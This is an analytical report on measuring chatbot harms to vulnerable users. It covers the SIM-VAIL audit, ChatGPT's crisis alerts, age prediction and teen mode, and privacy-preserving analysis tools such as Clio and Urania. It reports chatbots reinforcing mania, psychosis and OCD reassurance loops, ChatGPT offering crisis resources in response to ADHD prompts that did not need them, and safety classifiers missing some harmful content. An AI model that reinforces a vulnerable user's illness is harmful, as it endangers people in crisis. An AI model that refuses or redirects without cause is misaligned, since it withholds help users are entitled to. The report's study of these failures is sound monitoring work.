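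If OpenAI also used these notes in its next count, the measured prevalence could rise even if the users had not changed. Changes like this matter far more than sample size. In a sample of a million users, chance would usually move a 0.15% estimate by less than 0.01 percentage points, while the small change in specificity in the earlier example moved it by more than 0.05 percentage points. To show that a rise was real, OpenAI would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations.

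### An audit with simulated users

Researchers who simulate users do not have to search for rare cases, because they decide in advance which users are vulnerable. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, by researchers at Oxford, University College London, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, takes this approach with a method called SIM-VAIL. Simulated users with a mental-health vulnerability got worse responses than healthy ones.

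The researchers combined five vulnerabilities with six purposes to make 30 user profiles. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The purposes included getting agreement with a belief, playing down symptoms and getting help with a risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Two Claude models scored the conversations turn by turn and as a whole.

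The second half of the name stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop". *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, gives examples. Someone with OCD asks for reassurance about contamination, feels better briefly, and learns to ask again. Someone with mania describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep, and the chatbot's enthusiastic replies encourage them to do more and sleep less. Most of these replies would be harmless to someone else, but they do damage when repeated to a person whose illness they reinforce.

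Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with users who had OCD. Conversations also went better when users sought reassurance than when they glorified an extreme state, sought emotional dependence or wanted help with a risky action. Chatbots were usually fairly safe with OCD users, but not when those users sought emotional dependence or help with a risky action.

The choice of chatbot mattered most. A rough calculation from the study's test statistics suggests that differences between chatbots explained about twice as much of the variation in scores as differences between vulnerabilities. On the scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and the next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models had played the users and judged the results, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles.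 Its score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest. All nine models are now old, and newer versions were generally safer than their predecessors, except for Grok.

Scores got worse as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The simulated users were instructed to provoke a failure, so their persistence may explain some of this. Some conversations stayed safe, though, while some deteriorated slowly, some went wrong early and stayed that way, and others recovered. A monitor that graded only the last message would miss the bad replies in conversations that recovered.

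The researchers also tested whether one safer reply could change the rest of a conversation. They took the first reply that scored 7 or higher, replaced it with a safer version and let the conversation continue. Later replies were also safer throughout the five turns they tracked, though the estimated effect was only 0.41 points on the ten-point scale.

To check the automated scores, 27 clinicians provided 488 ratings of individual exchanges. The correlation between a clinician and the LLM judge was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge was about as reliable as a second clinician, but this is a low standard because the clinicians agreed only loosely with each other. Averaging over hundreds of conversations reduces random disagreement, but it does not remove a bias that the judge and the clinicians share.

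Multiplying a SIM-VAIL failure rate by OpenAI's prevalence figure would give a meaningless estimate of the number of victims, because the audit, as the University of Oxford points out, deliberately put the chatbots under stress. It also tested the models without the filters, memory and other features that companies add to their products.

The audit is more useful for deciding which groups to count separately. Users with signs of psychosis or mania are the smallest of OpenAI's three groups, yet the worst assistant behaviour in SIM-VAIL came in response to psychosis and mania. If the three groups were combined, the much larger number of users with signs of suicidal planning could hide a deterioration in this smaller group.

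### Alerts for adults

Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate another adult for ChatGPT to alert if they seem to be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the nominee has a week to accept. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message, without chat details, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

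The feature extends the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. Chakarian reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) that these alerts did not always work.

Human review prevents many false alerts, but it limits how many cases the system can handle. If 1% of 800 million users signed up and were no more likely than others to be in crisis, the hypothetical classifier with 99.9% specificity would send reviewers about 19,000 cases a week, or 112 an hour. At 99% specificity, it would send 540 an hour. If each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need about nine reviewers working at any time at 99.9% specificity and 45 at 99%. A stricter threshold would reduce the work but miss more people. Capacity already seems to be a problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with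 the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages.

Few people may know that the feature exists. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about it, and neither did a colleague who opened a new account. When the colleague asked about the feature in voice mode, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode and that adoption was "good", but gave no number. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. They may be the least willing to name a contact.

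Other companies respond differently, and the flags that trigger their responses are not comparable. Claude.ai shows a banner with crisis helplines, and Anthropic has added a tool for writing a short personal safety plan. According to Anthropic's description of its safeguards, the detection system also flags people who want to help someone else and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. So the number of banners shown would greatly overstate the number of users in crisis.

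Google's Gemini shows a one-touch link to a crisis hotline and keeps it visible for the rest of the conversation (Jones Bell and Richardson, *An update on our mental health work*, 2026). Meta goes furthest, with plans to alert first responders when someone appears to be at imminent risk of suicide, according to its July 2026 press release *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*. A mistaken flag could then send emergency services to the home of someone who was never in danger.

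None of these announcements includes a prevalence figure, but OpenAI's alerts could provide some of the missing evidence. Staff review every case before a notification goes out, so the company should know what share of the automated system's flags they reject. If it published that share each quarter, outsiders could estimate the system's precision for the most serious cases without learning anything about individual users.

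## Minors on ChatGPT: predicting age from behaviour

Minors may never mention their age, whereas people in crisis often write something that reveals it. A request for help with an essay on the French Revolution could come from a 14-year-old, an undergraduate or a teacher. ChatGPT asks for an age when someone opens an account, but a child can enter a false one. Since January 2026, OpenAI has therefore also used people's behaviour on ChatGPT to estimate which accounts belong to users under 18.

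### How the prediction works

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. The model has to combine these signals because none is enough by itself. For example, many adults ask about algebra at four in the afternoon, often because they have children.

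The prediction can override the date of birth a user entered. It can also change over time, so someone who has had the adult version for a year may lose it. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it defaults to the safer settings. At the January launch, these settings reduced exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting.

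OpenAI now moves flagged accounts into ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on August 18, 2026. It also automatically moves users who say they are 13 to 17, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version is the same chatbot with different settings, instructions and filters. It has no ads, and it adds break reminders, a warning before some image uploads, and a study mode that offers hints instead of answers. Parents who link their account to their child's can block ChatGPT at certain hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

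An adult mistakenly placed in teen mode gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that user's age.

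### Twelve million missed minors

The only public error rate comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Journal also reported that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* points out that an error rate like this could affect millions of teenagers. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

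If 12% of 100 million minors pass as adults, the system misses 12 million and finds 88 million. The share of adults it flags by mistake is not public. Suppose it is 2% of 900 million adult users. Then the system puts 18 million adults in teen mode, and its precision is 88 / (88 + 18), or 83%.

A classifier of this kind normally produces a score, and the company chooses the score at which it treats an account as a minor's. A lower cut-off correctly identifies more minors but also misclassifies more adults. Every error rate in the table except the 12% is invented.

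| Cut-off | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 million (25%) | 4.5 million (0.5%) | 94% |
| Middle | 12 million (12%) | 18 million (2%) | 83% |
| Low | 5 million (5%) | 54 million (6%) | 64% |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle finds 13 million more minors and wrongly flags 13.5 million more adults, or about one adult per minor. Lowering it again finds 7 million more minors but wrongly flags another 36 million adults, or about five per minor. Whether that is justified depends on what the flag does. It seems reasonable for five adults to lose violent role play until they take a selfie if that protects one 13-year-old. It would be much harder to justify if the flag kept adults from medical information.

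Mistaking a minor for an adult could also become more harmful if ChatGPT allowed erotic chats. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" with such chats for the first quarter of 2026, but postponed it indefinitely in early March. The Decoder reports that the company gave other priorities as the main reason but said internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part.

The number of minors the system misses depends on which minors the 12% refers to. Those who give their real age go into teen mode without a prediction. Suppose half of the 100 million do so. If the 12% applies only to the other half, the system misses 6 million. If it applies to all minors, the system misses 12 million, all of them among the 50 million who gave an adult age, so it misses 24% of the minors it has to identify.

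OpenAI had still not published better figures by August. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families, says in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that the company has published neither the false-positive nor the false-negative rate.

Adults wrongly flagged as minors are easy to find because they complain. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers stuck in teen mode, some of whom would rather cancel than send a selfie. Complaints don't show how common the error is, but OpenAI could publish the number of flagged users who later prove they are adults. This would be a minimum count of wrongly flagged adults, since some won't bother to verify their age and others will refuse. It wouldn't include minors the system missed, who have no reason to object to being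 treated as adults.

Minors whom the system takes for adults are a serious problem for monitoring because they get the adult version. Suppose that in a given week 2% of minors in teen mode receive a bad response, compared with 6% of the missed minors. Bad responses would then reach 1.76 million minors in teen mode and 720,000 missed minors. The missed minors would be 12% of all minors but 29% of those who received a bad response, and monitoring only flagged accounts would miss all of them.

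### Why minors are easier to count than people in crisis

The same error rates that give a precision of 83% for minors would give about 6% for users with explicit signs of suicidal planning, because those users are much rarer. ChatGPT has about nine adults for every minor, but about 670 other users for every user who shows such signs.

The total is also much less sensitive to small errors. In the earlier crisis example, one extra false flag per 2,000 users cut the estimated prevalence by more than a third. The same error rate would lower the estimate for minors only from 10% to 9.95%.

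A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 100 minors, compared with one or two people with explicit signs of suicidal planning. This should make recall easier to measure for minors, but measuring it requires knowing the users' ages. Clinicians can label a crisis from the text, whereas reviewers can only guess a user's age from a chat about homework. Asking the sampled users for ID would help, though minors who lied about their age are probably the least likely to agree.

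Teen mode needs a label that stays on the account, but OpenAI could estimate the number of minors without one. It could add up the probabilities its model assigns to accounts and then discard them. If the model gives each of 1,000 accounts a 10% chance of belonging to a minor, and its probabilities are accurate on average, about 100 of those accounts belong to minors.

### A week as a 13-year-old

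The best outside evidence on the system is *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment that the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm, released in October 2026. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between July 13 and August 17 and the rest between August 25 and September 28, after teen mode launched. Most of the accounts gave ages from 13 to 17, so they could not test the age prediction. To test it, the testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like much younger users.

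They sent about 1,000 prompts in over 160 chats across seven days, during and after school hours. They asked about middle-school homework, starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and getting their parents' permission. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, sometimes repeating the correct age, but none of the accounts moved into teen mode.

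*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the system deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age. Until then, users get some added content protections, though weaker ones than in teen mode. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw no change in safeguards during its test.

The institute's testers stopped after one week, short of the two-week limit, which weakens its claim that teens who register as adults "may never get the Teens experience". But the limit can't be a complete defence, because a 13-year-old who opens an account while in distress may go without the full protections for the two weeks when they matter most.

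The result is also weak evidence about the 12% figure. If each account had an independent 12% chance of being missed, all three would be missed only about twice in 1,000 tries. More likely, the system had not finished its prediction, or the test accounts did not look like those of real teenagers. The accounts were new, and account age is one of the signals the system uses.

OpenAI could have asked these users to confirm their age, since they stated it repeatedly and discussed middle-school topics for a week. A single statement would be weaker grounds for reclassifying an account, because an adult might be writing fiction, joking, or typing on behalf of a child. Confirming their age would have been only a minor inconvenience for an adult.

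Teen mode also treats teenagers as a single group. Testers found no differences in language, complexity or topics between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and those registered to 17-year-olds. Anyone monitoring minors should at least report results separately for each stated age.

### Alerts that did not reach parents

Besides the classifier, an alert depends on the teen and a parent having linked their accounts, the system flagging the conversation, and an OpenAI employee reviewing it. OpenAI told Engadget that it aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. When Common Sense Media tested the alerts in November 2025, some never came and the rest took from 24 to more than 48 hours.

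For the new test, the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent account before starting. The testers played four teenagers: one was suicidal, one cut herself, one was restricting her food after residential treatment, and one was purging up to twice a day. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

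OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. In *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story on the ABC News site, the company said that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls became active, which would make the findings inaccurate. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and others had not, but it kept its conclusion. The delay therefore can't explain every missing alert, though the institute doesn't report how many accounts it affected.

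OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help article only after the institute's test. Before then, a parent who linked accounts because they were worried about their child that evening could not have known that the alerts were not yet on.

Two accounts that the testers had used for weeks did produce alerts, four in total. Two alerts came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, one for self-harm and one for disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute infers from this that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single message is.

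That inference is plausible but premature. Accounts in use for weeks have a long history, but they have also been linked for weeks, so the test can't separate the two effects. A fairer comparison would use accounts linked a full day in advance, some with no history and others with months of ordinary homework questions. If the homework accounts triggered no alert after an explicit disclosure, the institute would have a much stronger case.

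Alerts should be measured per episode, meaning a stretch of conversation in which the teen appears to be in danger. Dividing the four alerts by the 792 prompts on those accounts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource would also be wrong, because one alert can cover many messages and parents should not receive hundreds of alerts. OpenAI could report the share of flagged episodes that led to an alert and the median delay.

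Even perfectly accurate alerts would cover only some of the minors in crisis, because OpenAI sends them only to parents with linked accounts, and a teen can unlink at any time. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Engadget that most parents don't use such controls, partly because companies make them hard to find. The families who do use them are probably not typical, so the number of alerts doesn't show how many teenagers are in danger.

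### Crisis referrals before and after the launch

The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested how ChatGPT responds to a teenager who needs help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts in advance and judged that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Before and after the launch, testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The table shows how often the replies to the 201 prompts included each kind of help.

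| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the three above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT made 77% of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted before the launch and 74% after it. The difference is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in hotlines is harder to attribute to chance, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, as the institute acknowledges. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped to show whether teen mode was responsible.

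The overall figures also combine subjects with very different results. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies included some resource in both periods, better than the average but below the institute's threshold of 95%.

A reply would count as "missed" if it named no hotline, professional or medical service, even if it urged a girl to tell her mother that night. The institute's clinicians judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT refused to give a calorie minimum or help hide an eating disorder from a parent, and it recognised fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging as physical dangers.

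The drop in questions deserves more attention than the referral rate. Before the launch, virtually all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teen felt faint or had taken laxatives. Afterwards, only 13% did, so both the assistant and anyone monitoring it get less information about the danger.

Replies also became about half as long but harder to read. On accounts whose owners were supposed to be 13, the average reading level of replies to the matched prompts rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth grade.

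OpenAI disputes the finding on referrals. It told Fried that, in its larger-scale data, ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 during the same period. This increase is hard to interpret without the figures. It could have happened because more teenagers were in crisis, or because ChatGPT was offering help to people who didn't need it. In the institute's test, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one. To show what the increase means, OpenAI would need to publish how often ChatGPT made a referral when one was warranted, and what share of its referrals were warranted.

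The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. The rating is a judgment of how severe and how likely the harms are, not an estimate of how many teenagers are harmed. The prompts were scripted, all the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the institute did not measure how well its raters agreed. Zhu's earlier test with a simulated teen account, *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, raised similar concerns about age assurance and delayed enforcement.

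According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute is funded by philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it tests. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* describes the institute as supported by the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI also saw a draft of the assessment and could point out factual errors, but had no say over the ratings. The funding seems unlikely to have influenced such a harsh verdict. If there is a bias, it may come from Common Sense Media's role as an advocate for children, which could make it readier to call an ambiguous result a failure.

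### Profiling everyone or asking everyone for ID

OpenAI has to analyse adults' habits too in order to find about 100 million minors. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* objects that such a system gathers ever more data about users, supposedly to protect young people but also to improve the model. Even if the age model needs only "general topics", OpenAI has to derive them from conversations in which people discuss their health, marriages and jobs.

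NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that chatbot companies need some form of age assurance, either traditional verification or prediction. With the error rates assumed above, prediction would lead OpenAI to ask 18 million adults for a selfie or an ID. Verifying everyone's age, the usual alternative, would mean asking all 900 million users, and would create a far larger collection of faces and documents that someone could steal. Many teenagers also have no government ID.

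The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to treat all users as underage unless they have verified that they are adults. OpenAI would then miss only the minors who fool the check, but every adult who wanted the full version would have to identify themselves.

Predicting age from behaviour is better than checking ID as long as teen mode remains mild and verification easy. The argument for checking ID gets stronger as the adult version becomes more dangerous for children. A feature such as erotic chat could justify checking the people who want to use it, while everyone else could keep using the assistant without a check.

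OpenAI's system still gives users less privacy than it could. Someone who doesn't want OpenAI to predict their age from their behaviour can email an objection or, if the option is available to them, avoid the prediction by giving Persona a selfie or ID. TechRadar described Persona as passing back only a yes or no, which would be enough to remove the teen protections, but OpenAI now says it receives a date of birth or an age prediction.

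Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether safety and privacy must come at each other's expense. In this case, they often don't have to. OpenAI could publish its error rates, limit what Persona sends back and delete old predictions without missing any more minors.

OpenAI shows no ads to accounts in teen mode, so it loses potential income from every adult it wrongly flags as a minor and can earn some from every minor it misses. This is a reason for someone other than OpenAI to measure the share of minors it misses. OpenAI also faces pressure to protect minors, including a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life after using ChatGPT.

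Google's YouTube has used a similar age-inference system since 2025. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says that YouTube's system wrongly caught "countless" adult accounts, but it's impossible to compare that description with OpenAI's error rate. Product ratings don't help much either, because a chatbot could get a bad rating for its answers even if it identified every minor correctly. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute*, for example, lists Google's Gemini with teen protections as "high risk" and Meta AI as "unacceptable risk". A fair comparison would need the share of minors missed and the share of adults flagged for each system, measured on users with independently verified ages.

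## Studying conversations without reading them: Anthropic Insights and its alternatives

OpenAI's age model uses login times and stated ages as well as topics, but a language model can infer a lot about someone from text alone. *Position* (2025), a paper about gaps in privacy research, cites Staab and colleagues' finding, first released in 2023, that language models can work out a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation.

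The clues can be small. A user who complains that fog has stopped the ferry to Alcatraz is probably near San Francisco, even if they never give an address. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that tools for removing explicit details, such as names of people and cities, do little to remove implicit ones, such as a well-known landmark.

To monitor groups such as non-native speakers or people in crisis, a company has to infer something that many of them never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) warns that personal details can combine to reveal things users don't expect. Keeping the results is a further risk. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study, cites researchers who recovered private information from an AI agent's memory.

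One way to limit the exposure is to let a model read the conversations and show people only the totals. Anthropic and Google have both built tools that do this, with different protections for users.

### How Anthropic Insights works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the tool that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose a woman asks Claude to help her write to her landlord in Leeds about damp that is making her asthma worse. Her conversation would go through six steps:

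1. Claude answers a researcher's question about the conversation, such as what task the user wants help with. Anthropic calls this question a facet.
2. The instructions tell Claude to leave out private information, so the answer might be "write a complaint to a landlord about damp".
3. Another model turns the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then groups nearby answers into clusters.
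4. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private information.
6. A model rates each description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the tool removes those that contain private information.

The tool also groups thousands of clusters into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to complaints about damp. If the answer to a question is a number or one of a fixed set of options, the tool counts the answers. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

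Anthropic tested the privacy steps on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. A model also made these ratings. It was 98% accurate on a test set of 1,237 examples, but it could miss some of the same leaks as the models that carry out the privacy steps.

These protections apply only when Anthropic uses the tool for research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that safety work uses a different version, whose results a few authorised staff can link to individual accounts. The safety version also skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. Because this version makes it possible to act on individuals as well as count groups, a company that monitors people in crisis would have to say which version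 it was using.

### What the tool can count

Anthropic Insights is good at identifying what people talk about. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and the tool put 94% of them in the right broad category. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. Across the 15 languages tested, accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, so the tool should not badly miscount topics among speakers of those languages.

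Identifying vulnerable users is harder than identifying topics. The appendix to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures don't cover questions about a user's emotional state or how Claude behaved. A monitor needs to know both to calculate a harm rate for people in crisis.

The tool also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A student who asks for help with an essay and then mentions that she has stopped eating could end up in a cluster about essays. A separate yes-or-no question about eating disorders would be a better way to find her, and Anthropic recommends fixed categories over clusters for measuring prevalence. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster that grows from one month to the next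 may not reflect any change in users.

Fixed categories also need careful wording. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small, so Anthropic suggests always offering an answer such as "nothing notable". Descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, partly because the instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm. Legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy".

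Clusters are more useful for finding where a classifier fails. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two generally agreed across clusters, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications and *Dungeons & Dragons* statistics.

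A company could check a crisis classifier the same way. If the classifier rarely flagged a cluster that Claude rated as worrying, reviewers would know where to look for missed cases.

### How a small group disappears

Suppose a pattern occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and the tool drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A sample of 250,000 will contain about 25 cases, so the tool may leave the pattern out of the results or merge those cases with other small clusters under a description that doesn't mention them. Either way, the analyst can't tell the results from those of a week in which the pattern never occurred.

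Doubling the sample to 500,000 would give 50 cases on average, but almost half of such samples would contain fewer. A sample of about 660,000 conversations would have around a 98% chance of reaching 50 and would cost only about $320 at the 2024 price. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowerment, used 1.5 million Claude conversations, in which a pattern this rare would occur about 150 times.

A large company can therefore find quite rare patterns, as long as it doesn't divide them further. Separate results for ten equally common languages would require 6.6 million conversations. A pattern must also meet the minimum number of accounts, and 50 conversations might come from only a dozen people.

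Another option is to filter the conversations first. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about American politics and ran the tool only on those. This makes a rare subject common within the sample, but the analysis leaves out any relevant conversations the filter misses.

Even when a small number is reported, it may be too imprecise to show a change. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used 250,000 conversations from one week to estimate that about 0.01% of American conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and that about 0.002% broke its election rules. If every conversation in the sample was American, those shares are about 25 and 5 conversations. A count of 5 is compatible with a true average from about 2 to 12, so a doubling the following week could easily be due to chance.

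Hiding small numbers doesn't always keep them secret, either. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must be "high".

### A mathematical guarantee

Anthropic Insights relies on models to leave out private details and on minimum group sizes to hide anyone unusual. Tamkin and colleagues say formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to the rich descriptions it produces. Google's researchers built a tool that offers one such guarantee, differential privacy.

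Take two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A method *M* turns a dataset into a published result, with some randomness along the way. *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including your conversation can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, or about 2.7. If a report had a 10% chance of mentioning bankruptcy without your conversation, it could have at most a 27% chance with it. A reader who saw bankruptcy in the report would learn little about whether you discussed it.

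The inequality holds no matter what the reader already knows. It also holds however badly a language model later processes the private result, because no processing can make that result less private.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to conversations. The tool first finds cluster centres with a private version of k-means and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It adds random noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The tool adds noise to the keyword counts, keeps the most common keywords, and gives only those to another model, which writes the summary without seeing any conversation.

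The woman with the damp flat might contribute the keywords "housing", "complaint" and "letter". The summary could mention her asthma only if the list included a suitable keyword and enough other people in the cluster had the same problem.

The drawback is that Urania misses many topics. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations, then measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The ε values in the table are totals for all the steps, including the choice of keywords.

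| Total ε | Largest factor by which one conversation can change a probability (e^ε) | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 8% |

None of these guarantees is strong. Even in the strictest setting, which Liu and colleagues call "high privacy", one conversation could in theory make a result 148 times as likely. The real leakage is probably far lower, since the formula describes the worst case. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google study that uses Urania to analyse requests for images, notes that a test of Urania found minimal leakage compared with alternatives.

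The same Google study praises the quality of Urania's summaries. Language models acting as evaluators chose them over the non-private version's 62% to 70% of the time, but when they scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Between the two loosest settings, the number of summaries fell by 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which. For anyone monitoring small groups, this is the most important open question about the tool.

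### Protecting a conversation or protecting a person

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation. If a man talks to an assistant about his drinking every night for 50 nights, removing any one of these conversations would barely change the published results, so the guarantee holds. But removing all 50 might change them a lot. With ε = 1 per conversation, removing all 50 could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^50, or about 5 followed by 21 zeros, so the guarantee gives him no meaningful protection.

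People who depend on an assistant are likely to use it often, so a privacy guarantee that covers each conversation separately protects them least. Anthropic's requirement that each cluster include a minimum number of accounts is better in this one respect, because one person's conversations can't form a cluster on their own.

Protecting the whole person requires more noise. The usual method for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the largest change one person can make to the count, divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. If one person may contribute up to 50 conversations and ε is 1, then:

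standard deviation = √2 × 50 / 1 ≈ 71

Noise of this size would hardly matter for a group of 100,000 conversations, but it would make the published figure for a group of 100 useless. More than a third of the time, that figure would be off by more than 50, and it could easily be negative.

Counting people instead of conversations mostly solves this. Each person can then change the count by at most 1, so the standard deviation falls to 1.4. The company would know that about 100 people had a crisis conversation that month, but not whether they had one each or 50 each. As a compromise, it could limit how many conversations count for each person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) does something similar for written summaries. It combines each user's conversations and caps their total influence. *CALLIOPE* (2026), another privacy-preserving tool, works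 from keywords without embeddings but still protects only one document at a time.

Repeated measurement also weakens the guarantee, because the ε values of successive reports add up. Someone who is in the data every week would have a total ε of 52 after a year of weekly counts at ε = 1. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would mean using ε = 1/52 each week, and the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 74, even with one count per person. Better accounting methods reduce the noise needed, but a monthly or quarterly figure would often be more sensible for a small group.

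Anthropic's newer system samples conversations every day, which lets the company study daily and hourly patterns, according to its June report on the economic uses of Claude (Anthropic, 2026). This helps with trends in the whole population, but the system does not follow one person over time, and Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy rules before supporting research that did. Emotional dependence that builds over weeks would therefore be difficult to see with this tool.

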